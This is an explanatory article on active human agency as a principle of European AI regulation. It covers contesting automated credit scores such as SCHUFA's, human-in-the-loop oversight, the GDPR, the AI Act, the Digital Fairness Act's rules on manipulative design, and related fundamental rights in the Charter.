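# Active human agency as a principle of AI regulation in Europe, and its relation to fundamental rights

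## What active human agency means

Active human agency is a person's practical power to understand, influence, contest and reverse an automated outcome that affects them. The phrase is used in a European debate about how far banks, employers and public offices may let software make decisions about people, and what they owe those people when they do. Its opposite, passive human agency, is the position of someone who receives an automated outcome and has little means to challenge it.

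A German loan application shows the difference. In July 2018 a woman applied to TeamBank's EasyCredit brand for a loan of 5,000 euros. TeamBank obtained a score for her from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. The score was 85.96 per cent, labelled "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA's database held no negative payment entries about her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

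She asked SCHUFA for an explanation. It answered several times, listing the types of data that generally go into its scores but refusing to reveal the formula, which it called a business secret. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who decided in June 2020 that SCHUFA had told her enough. She then took the commissioner to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden paused the case to put questions to the EU's Court of Justice and finally ruled in late 2025, more than seven years after the loan refusal. According to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), the judgment requires SCHUFA to describe how it used her data to reach her score, and the commissioner must make it do so. The ruling entitles her to understand her score, but it could not reverse the loan refusal because the lawsuit was only about the explanation.

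Someone in her position today has more legal protection, at least on paper. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the EU's consumer credit law, a consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assesses by automated processing can demand human intervention, which means a comprehensible explanation, a chance to put their own point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that rejects an application must also tell the applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the result. The rules took effect on 20 November 2026, according to Πιτσιλλούδης's Cyprus News Agency report, *Κανόνες της ΕΕ ενισχύουν την προστασία των καταναλωτών στις πιστώσεις* (2026). But a directive works through national laws, and some countries are late in adapting theirs. In October the European Commission gave Spain two months to do so,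 and the new guarantees for Spanish borrowers were not yet in force, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026).

People may also have rights on paper and still not get an answer. SCHUFA announced in April 2025 that it would move to a fully transparent score, with twelve criteria and published points for each. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) later reviewed case reports that consumer advice centres collected between March and May 2026, after the scoring system changed. People said their scores had dropped, sometimes sharply, although their finances and payment habits had not changed, and SCHUFA did not always give them a concrete reason when they asked. Because the reports come only from people who sought help, they do not show how common the problem is. They do suggest that a company can publish the rules of a score without explaining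 an individual's score.

### Where the phrase comes from

Fanni, Steinkogler, Zampedri and Pierson introduced the contrast between active and passive human agency in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (*AI and Society*, 2022). They approach the subject from media and communication studies, where agency is largely a question of who holds power over whom. They argue that AI systems increasingly mediate people's access to things they need, such as medical advice. Because these systems are opaque and partly autonomous, the people affected can seldom get a faulty result corrected. EU policy papers had praised human agency without giving anyone an enforceable way to exercise it. They conclude that legislation should oblige organisations to offer contestation (a procedure for challenging a decision and having it reviewed) and redress (any means of correcting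 a wrong decision). They want both built into systems from the start, and they recommend a procedure that the EU's final AI law adopted only in part.

They call the people they want to protect "users". This is confusing because the 2021 draft of that law, which they were criticising, used "user" to mean the organisation running the system. Under that definition, a right for "users" to challenge a credit score would belong to the bank. The term "affected person" avoids this confusion.

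Active human agency draws on the media scholar Nicholas Garnham's theory of mediation. Mediation occurs when something comes between people and the world, or between one person and another, and shapes how they understand it. Other people can mediate, as journalists do when they choose what counts as news. Symbols and tools can too. A writer encodes a meaning in symbols, for example, and a reader in another culture may decode a different one. Fanni and colleagues place AI where people, symbols and tools meet. A credit score fits this description because software turns a person into a number, and a bank employee reads the number as a statement about that person.

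Garnham also separates technology from technique. A radio set is a technology, while making programmes, drawing up schedules and selling advertising are techniques, the socially learned ways of using it, which depend on who has money and power. A radio's electronics do not require advertising. By the same reasoning, a scoring model does not require a bank to treat a low score as final. That is the bank's practice, and legislators can change it without changing the model.

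Fanni and colleagues also use the radio to illustrate active agency. Its owner could see what it was, paint it, or destroy it by dropping it in water. If it was faulty, the owner could complain and get a replacement or refund. They argue that people facing an AI system have lost this agency and that redress would restore it.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the buyer of a radio has a contract with a shop and can hear that the set is broken. The woman in the German case had no contract with SCHUFA and could not tell whether her score of 85.96 per cent was a malfunction or what the model was built to produce. Worse, the right to return a set never gave listeners any say over the programmes, and most people who object to a credit decision are objecting to what a working system decided rather than to a fault in it.

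Garnham might have had different doubts. The abstract of *Emancipation, the media, and modernity* (2000), the book that Fanni and colleagues draw on, warns that "an active audience can be actively involved in its own domination". *A bracing walk round the agora* (2000), a review in Times Higher Education, noted that Garnham was addressing fellow academics, particularly in media studies. The book's subject was not credit scores, but the warning applies to them too. A person who rearranges their bank accounts every month to improve their score is extremely active but has no more power over the scoring formula than before. To be a useful term, "active" has to mean having power over the outcome, not just being busy.

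The main worked example in Fanni and colleagues' paper is a healthcare chatbot. Nabla, a software company, tested whether a language system could handle tasks ranging from booking-desk conversations to diagnosis. The chatbot advised a mock patient who was struggling to breathe to stretch, encouraged another who asked about suicide, and suggested that a third, who felt sad, recycle old electronics. Nabla concluded that the software was unfit for talking to patients. Fanni and colleagues take the episode as a sign that a patient could do little about such advice, because the patient may not know that a machine is talking, cannot check where the advice comes from, and has no procedure for getting it corrected.

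The medical chatbot is an odd example to use in arguing for contestation. No real patient was involved, the company found the fault itself, and the test dates from 2020, several generations of models ago. More importantly, a complaints procedure is a poor remedy for advice that can kill someone within the hour. Testing before release is what protects patients from such advice. The case for contestation is much stronger where an organisation uses the output to decide something about a person, because a loan applicant cannot ignore a refusal the way a patient can ignore a chatbot. Credit, jobs and benefits are therefore better test cases than conversation.

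### Agency, autonomy, control and oversight

Policy documents tend to use these four words as if they were one, and they come apart quite easily.

Agency is the capacity to act so that the outcome depends on what one does. Autonomy is governing oneself by forming one's own aims and choosing for one's own reasons, without manipulation. Control is the ability to determine what a system does, for instance by starting it, changing its settings or switching it off. Human oversight is the monitoring of a running system by people who can understand, override and stop it.

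The loan applicant may have thought hard about why she wants the money and decided to apply entirely on her own. Her autonomy is intact, but she has no agency over the score because she cannot influence it. Another applicant might have the opposite problem. He uses his bank's excellent appeals process to overturn a refusal, so he has plenty of agency over the bank's decision. But his autonomy is badly compromised, because he wanted the loan only because a personalised advertising system had pushed him for weeks towards a purchase he would otherwise have found silly.

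A person can also have control without influence or oversight. An applicant who can withdraw her application at any moment controls whether the software scores her, but this gives her no influence on the score. A bank manager with the authority to shut the scoring software down has a great deal of control, but provides no oversight without ever looking at what the software produces.

### In, on and out of the loop

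Engineers and lawyers often describe human involvement in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop when no decision takes effect until that person acts. A person is on the loop when the system acts but the person can step in, and out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene.

The image of a human in or on the loop is vague, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes asking instead what causal role the human plays in the decision. With a human in the loop, the process yields no decision without the human's contribution. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself unless the human redirects it. Suppose one bank's software drafts refusals that a clerk must approve, while another bank's software sends refusals automatically after giving a clerk ten minutes to veto them. An older scale of automation levels treats approval and veto as neighbouring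 steps, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind. The difference is clear when the clerk is away, because the first bank then sends no refusals while the second sends all of them.

The same person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes if the car needs confirmation before making them, and on the loop for the choice of route if the car picks one and the driver can override it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so the driver can only adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a third, anticipatory form of being on the loop.

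Having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee effective oversight. A clerk who must approve every refusal and does so without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing, so Fanni and colleagues go too far when they describe people in the loop as retaining full control over the decision. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and whose position allows them to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. A well-prepared person on the loop may therefore protect people better than an inattentive person in the loop.

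It also matters whether the human can form a judgment without the machine. A judge who receives a computed risk of reoffending still has the file, the hearing and the law, and could decide without the number. A surgeon who works through an augmented-reality display sees some tissue boundaries only because the system draws them. Both are in the loop, but the surgeon has much less to check the system against. Baum and Laux treat this as a matter of degree and mention analysts whose intuitions have been shaped by years of using a predictive model. Experienced loan officers could well be in the same position.

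Whether a human is in the loop for the loan depends partly on where the process begins and ends. A bank employee might be in the loop for TeamBank's lending decision but is outside SCHUFA's production of the score. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when lenders rely on it heavily. Timing also matters, because a manager who reads the logs every Friday can improve next week's decisions but does not reverse the software's refusal of an applicant on Monday.

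The people in and on these loops work for the bank or the bureau, and the applicant has no place in them. Fanni and colleagues list the loop positions among the forms of agency for "users". This seems to be the weakest step in their reasoning, because putting an employee in the loop gives power to the employee rather than the applicant.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Fanni and colleagues list the loop positions among the forms of agency for 'users', and this is the weakest step in their reasoning: putting an employee in the loop gives power to the employee."*

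Whether any of that power reaches the applicant depends on whether she can get the employee to look at her case again.

### Whose agency a rule protects

At least three parties can hold agency over an automated decision. The affected person is the person the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank or a benefits office. The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to monitor the system and intervene in it. The provider, which is further removed from the decision, develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

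The interests of officials who use AI and the people affected by their decisions can differ, as a hypothetical case shows. A city benefits office buys software that recommends who should receive housing support. A new rule requires an official to confirm every refusal and allows the official to overturn any recommendation. Marta applies, the software recommends refusal, and an official named Brandt reads her file for a minute and confirms. Brandt can use his new power for or against applicants, since he may also overturn a recommendation to grant support. Marta receives the same letter she would have received without the rule, with no reasons and no one to call.

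If the rule instead required the office to give Marta reasons and to reconsider her case if she asked, she would gain something, but Brandt might still have one minute per file. A rule requiring the provider to hand over logs and proper instructions would help the office, which might otherwise understand its software no better than Marta does. It would help Marta only if the office chose to use what it learned on her behalf.

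Enforcement can likewise help future applicants without giving those already refused what they applied for. In September 2025, the Hamburg data protection commissioner announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when they asked. It worked to improve its process during the proceedings, which should help later applicants, but the fine does not give the refused customers a card.

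### The Charter, the GDPR and the AI Act

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Among other things, it protects private life, personal data and equal treatment, and guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal. It affects private companies such as banks mostly through legislation that sets out its rights in more detail.

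The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main law on personal data since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits them if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents.

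Fanni and colleagues misread the law when they call the safeguards in Article 22 voluntary. For decisions that rest on a contract or on consent, the organisation "shall implement suitable measures", as quoted in the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*. These measures must include at least human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a way to contest the decision. Fanni and colleagues do fairly object that "suitable" leaves organisations a lot of discretion.

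The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it places stricter duties on systems that pose greater risks. An AI system is high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring or public benefits, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

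A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Loan applicants rejected before then have to rely on the GDPR and on whatever version of the consumer credit rules their country has passed.

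## How European policy documents define human agency

European institutions first treated human agency as a matter of ethics and only later, partly, as a matter of law. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent panel that advises the European Commission, issued a statement on artificial intelligence. Its members objected to calling machines autonomous because autonomy in the moral sense belongs to people. They held that people must stay free to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to software. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an announcement by TU Delft, the rapporteur's university, describes the statement as the cornerstone of the AI ethics guidelines then in preparation.

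### The 2019 guidelines

The Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines contain seven voluntary requirements for AI systems, the first of which is "human agency and oversight".

That heading covers both informed choice and human oversight of the system. Informed choice means that people should have the knowledge and tools to understand an AI system reasonably well, and that the system should help them choose in line with their own goals. The experts saw manipulation as a particular threat to informed choice, because software can influence mental processes that people do not notice.

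Informed choice belongs to the people who deal with an AI system, such as shoppers or loan applicants, while oversight is a job for the staff of the organisation that runs it. A bank could train its overseers well and still trick customers into borrowing, or be honest with customers and have nobody monitoring the software. Putting both ideas under one heading made it easy for later drafters to provide for oversight and consider agency dealt with.

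The guidelines' passage on human agency covers understanding and choice but contains very little about getting a wrong decision reversed. In it, the experts wrote that people should be able to challenge a system "where possible", and they called the GDPR's right concerning solely automated decisions key to autonomy. They dealt with contesting decisions mainly under fairness, and with redress under accountability. The document contains all the elements of active human agency, but they are spread across different sections.

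It is also unclear whose agency the experts had in mind. They wrote of "users", and elsewhere described end-users as people who engage with an AI system directly or indirectly. They put everyone else affected by the system in a separate category. A woman whose bank buys a score about her could belong to either group. A self-assessment checklist they published in July 2020 is clearer. Its glossary uses a separate word, "subject", for a person whom a system affects, and gives the recipient of a social benefit as an example.

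The experts' account of oversight also does not clearly distinguish approving a decision from vetoing it. They defined a human in the loop as someone able to intervene in every decision cycle, which they thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Under this definition, a clerk who can only veto automatic refusals could count as in the loop.

### What the legislators kept

The Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence of February 2020 welcomed all seven requirements, but its list of what a future law should demand of high-risk systems included human oversight and left out human agency. The Commission chose this list because it wanted to fill gaps in existing law. It found that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability or human oversight.

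Two of the White Paper's examples of oversight come close to protecting the affected person. In one, only a human may decide to reject an application for social security benefits. In the other, software may reject a credit card application as long as human review is possible afterwards, but the example doesn't specify who can start the review. An applicant who can start it herself has some agency over the result, but if only the bank can, she depends on it to review its own refusals.

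The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, separated the two halves of the 2019 requirement. It made oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems (Article 14) but left most of informed choice to other laws. The proposal protected informed choice mainly by banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain groups' vulnerabilities. These bans applied only where physical or psychological harm was likely, so they did not cover manipulation that caused only financial loss. The Commission explained that laws on data protection, consumers and digital services could cover other manipulation of adults. The proposal also gave affected persons no right to complain or to receive an explanation.

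The presidents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles in December 2022. They declared that everyone should be able to make their own informed choices in the digital environment, and committed themselves to human supervision of all outcomes affecting people's safety and fundamental rights. They also promised to ensure that technologies such as AI are not used "to pre-empt people's choices", for example in health, education or employment.

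The Declaration's wording goes further than that of any of the other texts. Its commitment to supervision covers outcomes rather than a list of high-risk systems, so it would apply to a credit score whatever kind of software produced it. Its promise that AI will not pre-empt people's choices would apply to a hiring tool that hides certain vacancies from certain people, who could hardly contest this because they would not know about the vacancies. But the Declaration is a political commitment and does not itself change anyone's legal rights, so a rejected applicant could quote it in a complaint, though she would need a binding law to win.

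Recital 27 of the final AI Act of 2024 returns to the 2019 guidelines and describes their seven principles as non-binding. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. They help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties of their own. Recital 27 reports the experts' view that human agency and oversight means developing and using AI as a tool that serves people, respects dignity and personal autonomy, and remains under appropriate human control.

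The guidelines contain no such sentence. The sentence follows an amendment that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The amendment would have put six of the seven principles, all but accountability, into an article and obliged companies to make their best efforts to follow them. During the negotiations, legislators moved the principles to the recital, merely encouraging companies to consider them and suggesting them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. The new definition keeps autonomy as something to respect, but unlike the old one, it does not mention people's knowledge, their tools or their ability to challenge the system.

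### Informed choice as protection from manipulation

Where informed choice became binding law, it mostly took the form of prohibitions on manipulating people. Default settings are a good test of these prohibitions because they influence people without forcing or deceiving them.

Suppose a video service uses software to set autoplay separately for each customer. The software turns autoplay on for people it predicts will leave it on and keep watching, and off for those who would find it irritating and might cancel. The service has told no lies, and anyone can change the setting in two taps, but it has chosen each customer's setting by predicting whether she will leave it alone.

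Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not have intended to distort people's decisions. A similar ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the final Act also covers serious financial harm. The Commission's guidelines on the article give the example of software that targets desperate people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

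Article 5 would almost certainly not prohibit the autoplay default, because an extra episode on a weeknight falls far short of significant harm. A court might conceivably find the default manipulative, since the customer does not know why her setting differs from her neighbour's, but manipulation alone is not enough for the ban to apply. The harm threshold also keeps ordinary advertising, and most of the small pushes that people meet every day, outside the ban.

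The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, has a lower threshold because it does not require proof of significant harm. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates people, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law's recitals give default settings that are very difficult to change as an example. The autoplay default can be changed in two taps, so it would probably be allowed.

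Article 25 might not apply, because it covers online platforms. The law defines these as services that spread material supplied by other people, so a site for home-made videos is covered, but a service that streams its own catalogue generally is not. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the article also excludes practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers.

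Separate rules in the Digital Services Act cover recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see next. Platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and how people can change those criteria. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's behaviour or preferences. These rules still allow platforms to make the profiled version the default.

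A platform may not make a user's choice pointless. In October 2025, an Amsterdam judge ruled against Meta in interim proceedings brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram let people choose a feed without profiling, but returned them to the profiled one when they moved around the app or reopened it. The judge considered this a breach of the Digital Services Act and ordered Meta to preserve people's choice. On that reasoning, a platform would risk breaching the Act if it kept turning autoplay back on after users had turned it off, but not if it only had autoplay on at the start.

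### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend the rules on deceptive design from platforms to all traders who deal with consumers online. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

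Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. An annex lists ten deceptive designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. They include false claims of low stock, nagging pop-ups and pre-ticked add-ons, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could extend this list without new legislation. If a travel site pre-ticked the insurance box for customers its software predicted were nervous, the authorities could act on the pre-ticked box alone, without showing that the personalisation manipulated anyone.

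Autoplay is a harder case because the consumer buys nothing when the next video starts. The proposal therefore treats continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", a concept that consumer law has mostly associated with buying. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as a clarification of how the existing law already works. Under this approach, a subscriber who watches another episode makes an economic decision even though she pays nothing extra, and a trader could break the law by distorting that decision.

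Article 17 addresses addictive design. It names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. For adults, its main remedy is an option to turn these features off. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal on children's safety online.

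Our imaginary video service already has a working off switch, so Article 17 would leave its personalised default largely unchanged. The restrictions on personalised advertising and pricing would not apply either, since a playback setting is neither an advertisement nor a price. A regulator could still invoke the general ban in Article 10, arguing that choosing a setting by predicting a customer's inertia manipulates her. The company would reply that Article 17 deals specifically with autoplay and requires only an off switch, and it seems to have the easier argument unless legislators clarify how the provisions relate. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, wants that clarification so that an off switch cannot become a defence for manipulation.

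The proposal would let authorities judge a practice from the standpoint of vulnerable consumers, including people made vulnerable by a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues approve of recognising that circumstances, and not just categories such as age, can make people vulnerable. But the wording sets a high threshold, so a customer's state of mind may give her little protection. Domínguez de Olazábal points to exhaustion and loneliness as conditions that change how people respond to commercial pressure. Autoplay works best on a tired viewer at midnight, but she would have trouble showing that her tiredness was grave enough to qualify.

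### Who has to find the switch

Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups. Her broader objection is that the proposal still expects people to protect themselves. She welcomes the blacklist but does not see why the Commission would ban some manipulative designs outright, yet mostly require a way to turn off designs that companies test and refine to keep people online.

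The personalised default makes her objection stronger. Our service turned autoplay on for the customers its software predicted would leave it on. If the predictions are any good, most of the people the off switch is supposed to help won't use it. The customers most likely to look for it are those whose autoplay was already off.

EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* instead calls for companies to obtain explicit consent before using features that demand a lot of attention or data, including tracking, personalised pricing and algorithms designed to increase engagement. When manipulation is plausible, the trader would have to prove that it had complied with the law. EDRi's *Civil society calls for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act* also proposes a general duty on companies to ensure that their interfaces and personalisation do not exploit vulnerability. Such a duty would direct scrutiny to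 how the service chose the default, without requiring the customer to do anything.

The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected the option partly because this would disrupt business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal's account of the impact assessment. The concern about experience has some merit, because many people like the next episode to start by itself and would have to find the setting to turn the feature on. The Commission also saw the ability to switch such features on or off as a form of power for individuals. In early 2025 the head of its consumer law unit said that the Commission was looking for ways "to give users more effective control", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*.

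An off switch is valuable by the standard of active human agency because a person who uses it changes the outcome immediately, without having to file a form, hire a lawyer or litigate for seven years. The applicant with the SCHUFA score had no comparable way to change the outcome.

Under the proposal, authorities could act against deceptive designs without waiting for a customer to sue, and in some cross-border cases the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025) reports that large technology companies had argued during the consultation that existing EU law already addressed these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees, since existing law often did prohibit deceptive design. But the designs spread anyway, because regulators had to establish unfairness through complicated assessments each time.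 A blacklist removes that work, which is a good reason to have one even if it bans little that was previously lawful.

The figures do not settle the dispute. The Commission estimates that its proposed measures could together prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time, but this combined estimate cannot show that an off switch is as good as a different default. According to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*, 58 per cent of respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted addictive features off for everyone unless a person turned them on, and 78 per cent wanted them off for minors. Domínguez de Olazábal gives the 58 per cent as a share of only those respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, which would make it weaker evidence of majority support. More than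 7,500 people and organisations took part, but they chose to do so, and people who are happy with features such as autoplay seldom respond to such consultations.

Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of the cookie banner. Companies made consent to tracking confusing and tedious, and the resulting irritation became an argument against privacy law. The comparison is a fair warning about off switches buried in confusing menus. It is also awkward for EDRi, because cookie banners are how companies have put a demand for explicit consent into practice. If every feature designed to hold attention needed consent, companies would have good reason to ask for it often and annoyingly. The proposed ban on repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision would help if it also covered these requests.

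For autoplay, an off-by-default rule still looks better than a switch alone, because people who miss the feature will notice its absence and can turn it on once, while people it keeps up at night may never think of it as a setting. The case is weaker for recommendations. A video service with all personalisation turned off may be hard to use, and a customer asked to consent on her first visit does not yet know what she is choosing between.

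### The November 2026 joint statement

Five days after the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, two of its advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement with human agency in the title. The European Group on Ethics had also published a statement in 2018, before the guidelines. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two bodies argue that AI poses unusual problems for governments and that the old safeguards are no longer enough.

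The advisers recommend that the EU enforce the AI Act and related laws without compromising them, and let regulation evolve with the technology. Lower-risk applications may progress faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. Europe should be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. The advisers also call for continuous monitoring, incident reporting and learning from near misses.

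In this programme, the advisers attach oversight to particular kinds of deployment but do not do the same for agency. The statement's abstract lists agency last among the things that responsible innovation must safeguard, after security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability. It does not define agency or name anyone who holds it. In *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), DG Humana, a small American nonprofit, asks whether a promise to protect agency concerns the operator, the overseer or the person the system acts on.

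The surrounding text leaves open whose agency is meant. The advisers open by observing that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI, and any of the three could be losing agency. Their most concrete proposals, however, concern Europe's own expertise, evaluation infrastructure and technological sovereignty. These would give public authorities more power over the companies that build AI, which may well benefit individuals but would not in itself give them power over decisions about themselves.

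The same gap appears in the advisers' concern with deployments that are difficult to reverse. A bank can quickly withdraw its scoring software, so the deployment counts as easy to reverse. But applicants the bank had already rejected would still have no loan, and none of the recommendations in the abstract would require it to review their applications again.

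## The fundamental rights behind the principle

None of the Charter's 54 articles mentions agency or entitles anyone to a decision made by a human. To argue that active human agency is a fundamental right, a lawyer has to derive it from rights the Charter contains. How she derives it determines whether a government can give up a little agency in exchange for something else, such as faster benefit payments.

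### Dignity, condition or means

Agency could be part of human dignity. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, takes roughly this position in its treaty on AI. The treaty's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes individual autonomy as an aspect of dignity. According to the report, AI should not undermine people's agency or "reduce them to mere data points", and people need control over the use and impact of AI in their lives.

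Basing agency on dignity would give it very strong protection in EU law, because Article 1 of the Charter declares dignity inviolable. Governments may limit most rights for a good enough reason, but not dignity. If a fully automated refusal violated dignity, it would be unlawful however accurate the software was and however much money it saved. An automated approval would presumably be unlawful too, which is a difficulty for this view because few people feel degraded by being approved automatically.

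In practice, dignity is hard to rely on because judges find a breach only when the treatment is serious enough. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice relied on dignity when it ruled that a member state could not punish an asylum seeker by withdrawing his housing, food or clothing, even for a short time. Being refused a credit card is far less serious. However strong the philosophical argument that machine judgment is degrading in itself, a lawyer who relied on Article 1 alone would probably lose.

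Agency could instead be a condition for exercising other rights. Suppose the housing software from the earlier example refuses Marta because of her foreign surname. She has a right not to suffer discrimination, but she can't exercise it unless she finds out what happened and takes the case to someone who can reverse the refusal. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that people may lack the information to recognise a violation or to identify who is responsible. On this view, whenever a decision affects one of a person's rights, the law must give them information, reasons and a way to challenge it. A government may restrict these entitlements if it has good grounds. It may also let software make the decision, provided the person can challenge it effectively afterwards.

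The least demanding view is that human control is one means of protecting rights, alongside testing, audits and supervision by public authorities. Sirpa Rautio, who directs the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, told a conference in April 2026 that organisations rely heavily on human review to limit risks. She did not suggest abandoning it, but she pointed out that review may not be enough if the system is flawed, for example by bias, so it cannot be the only safeguard (Rautio, 2026, *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026*). If human control is only a means, however, a government could drop it wherever other safeguards protected people better.

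These views lead to different conclusions in a fairly simple case. Suppose independent auditors have shown that the city's software is more accurate than Brandt, the official who used to decide, and that it does not discriminate. The software correctly refuses Marta, but nobody can tell her why. If human control is only a means, she has no complaint, because her rights were safe. If agency is a condition for exercising rights, she does have one, because she cannot tell whether her refusal was correct, even from an audit of the software's general performance. If agency is part of dignity, she would have a complaint even with a perfect explanation, because no human being decided her case.

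The Charter's text best fits the middle position. It gives affected people the rights to see their data, have it corrected, be heard, receive reasons and go to court, but it does not require an official to approve anything. The AI Act leans more towards treating human control as a means. Pavlidis argues in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* that fundamental rights work in the Act as legal thresholds and procedural triggers. For example, a risk to rights can put a system in the high-risk category, and the provider and deployer then have to arrange human oversight, among other things.

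### The Charter articles that matter most

Dignity (Article 1) is most plausibly at stake when software uses a person's body as evidence against them. Between 2016 and 2019, an EU-funded project called iBorderCtrl tested a virtual border guard in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. *Background study on the fundamental rights implications of the use of AI* (Kasapi, 2025) reports that the system questioned travellers from outside the EU and analysed their tiny facial movements for signs of lying. It was a pilot and is unlikely to go into official use. If a border service did turn a traveller away on the basis of this analysis, she could argue that it had ignored what she said and judged her by her facial movements.

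Article 7 protects private and family life, the home and communications. A benefits office would interfere with a claimant's private life if its software inferred from her electricity use that she secretly lived with a partner, and stopped her payments. The inference would be intrusive even if it were correct.

Article 8, on personal data, requires fair processing for specified purposes and gives people the right to see their data and have it corrected. If a phone company's software rejected a man because a credit bureau had confused him with a debtor of the same name, Article 8 would help him because he could prove that the record was wrong. The applicant with the SCHUFA score was in a harder position because she was disputing a prediction rather than a fact.

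A platform's upload filter affects freedom of expression and information (Article 11) when it wrongly blocks a parody as a pirated film. People who would have watched the parody also lose the chance to see it, and they are unlikely to find out. In a 2022 case that Poland brought over EU copyright law, the Court of Justice held that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with Article 11.

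Non-discrimination (Article 21) has a similar problem. One of Rautio's examples is a recruitment system that favours men. A woman it rejects sees only her own rejection, so she cannot notice the pattern. Employers can also discriminate without recording anyone's sex or ethnicity. The Council of Europe's handbook gives postcodes and spending habits as examples of apparently neutral data that can stand in for such characteristics.

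The right to good administration (Article 41) comes closest to a general right of agency against officials. It includes the right to be heard before an unfavourable individual decision, to see one's file and to receive reasons. If the European Commission used software to reject a scientist's grant application and sent her only a score, she could invoke this right. But Article 41 binds only EU bodies. The Court of Justice has recognised similar duties as general principles of EU law, which national authorities must observe when they apply that law. A city that hands out purely national housing support may not be bound by either, in which case Marta would have to rely on national administrative law.

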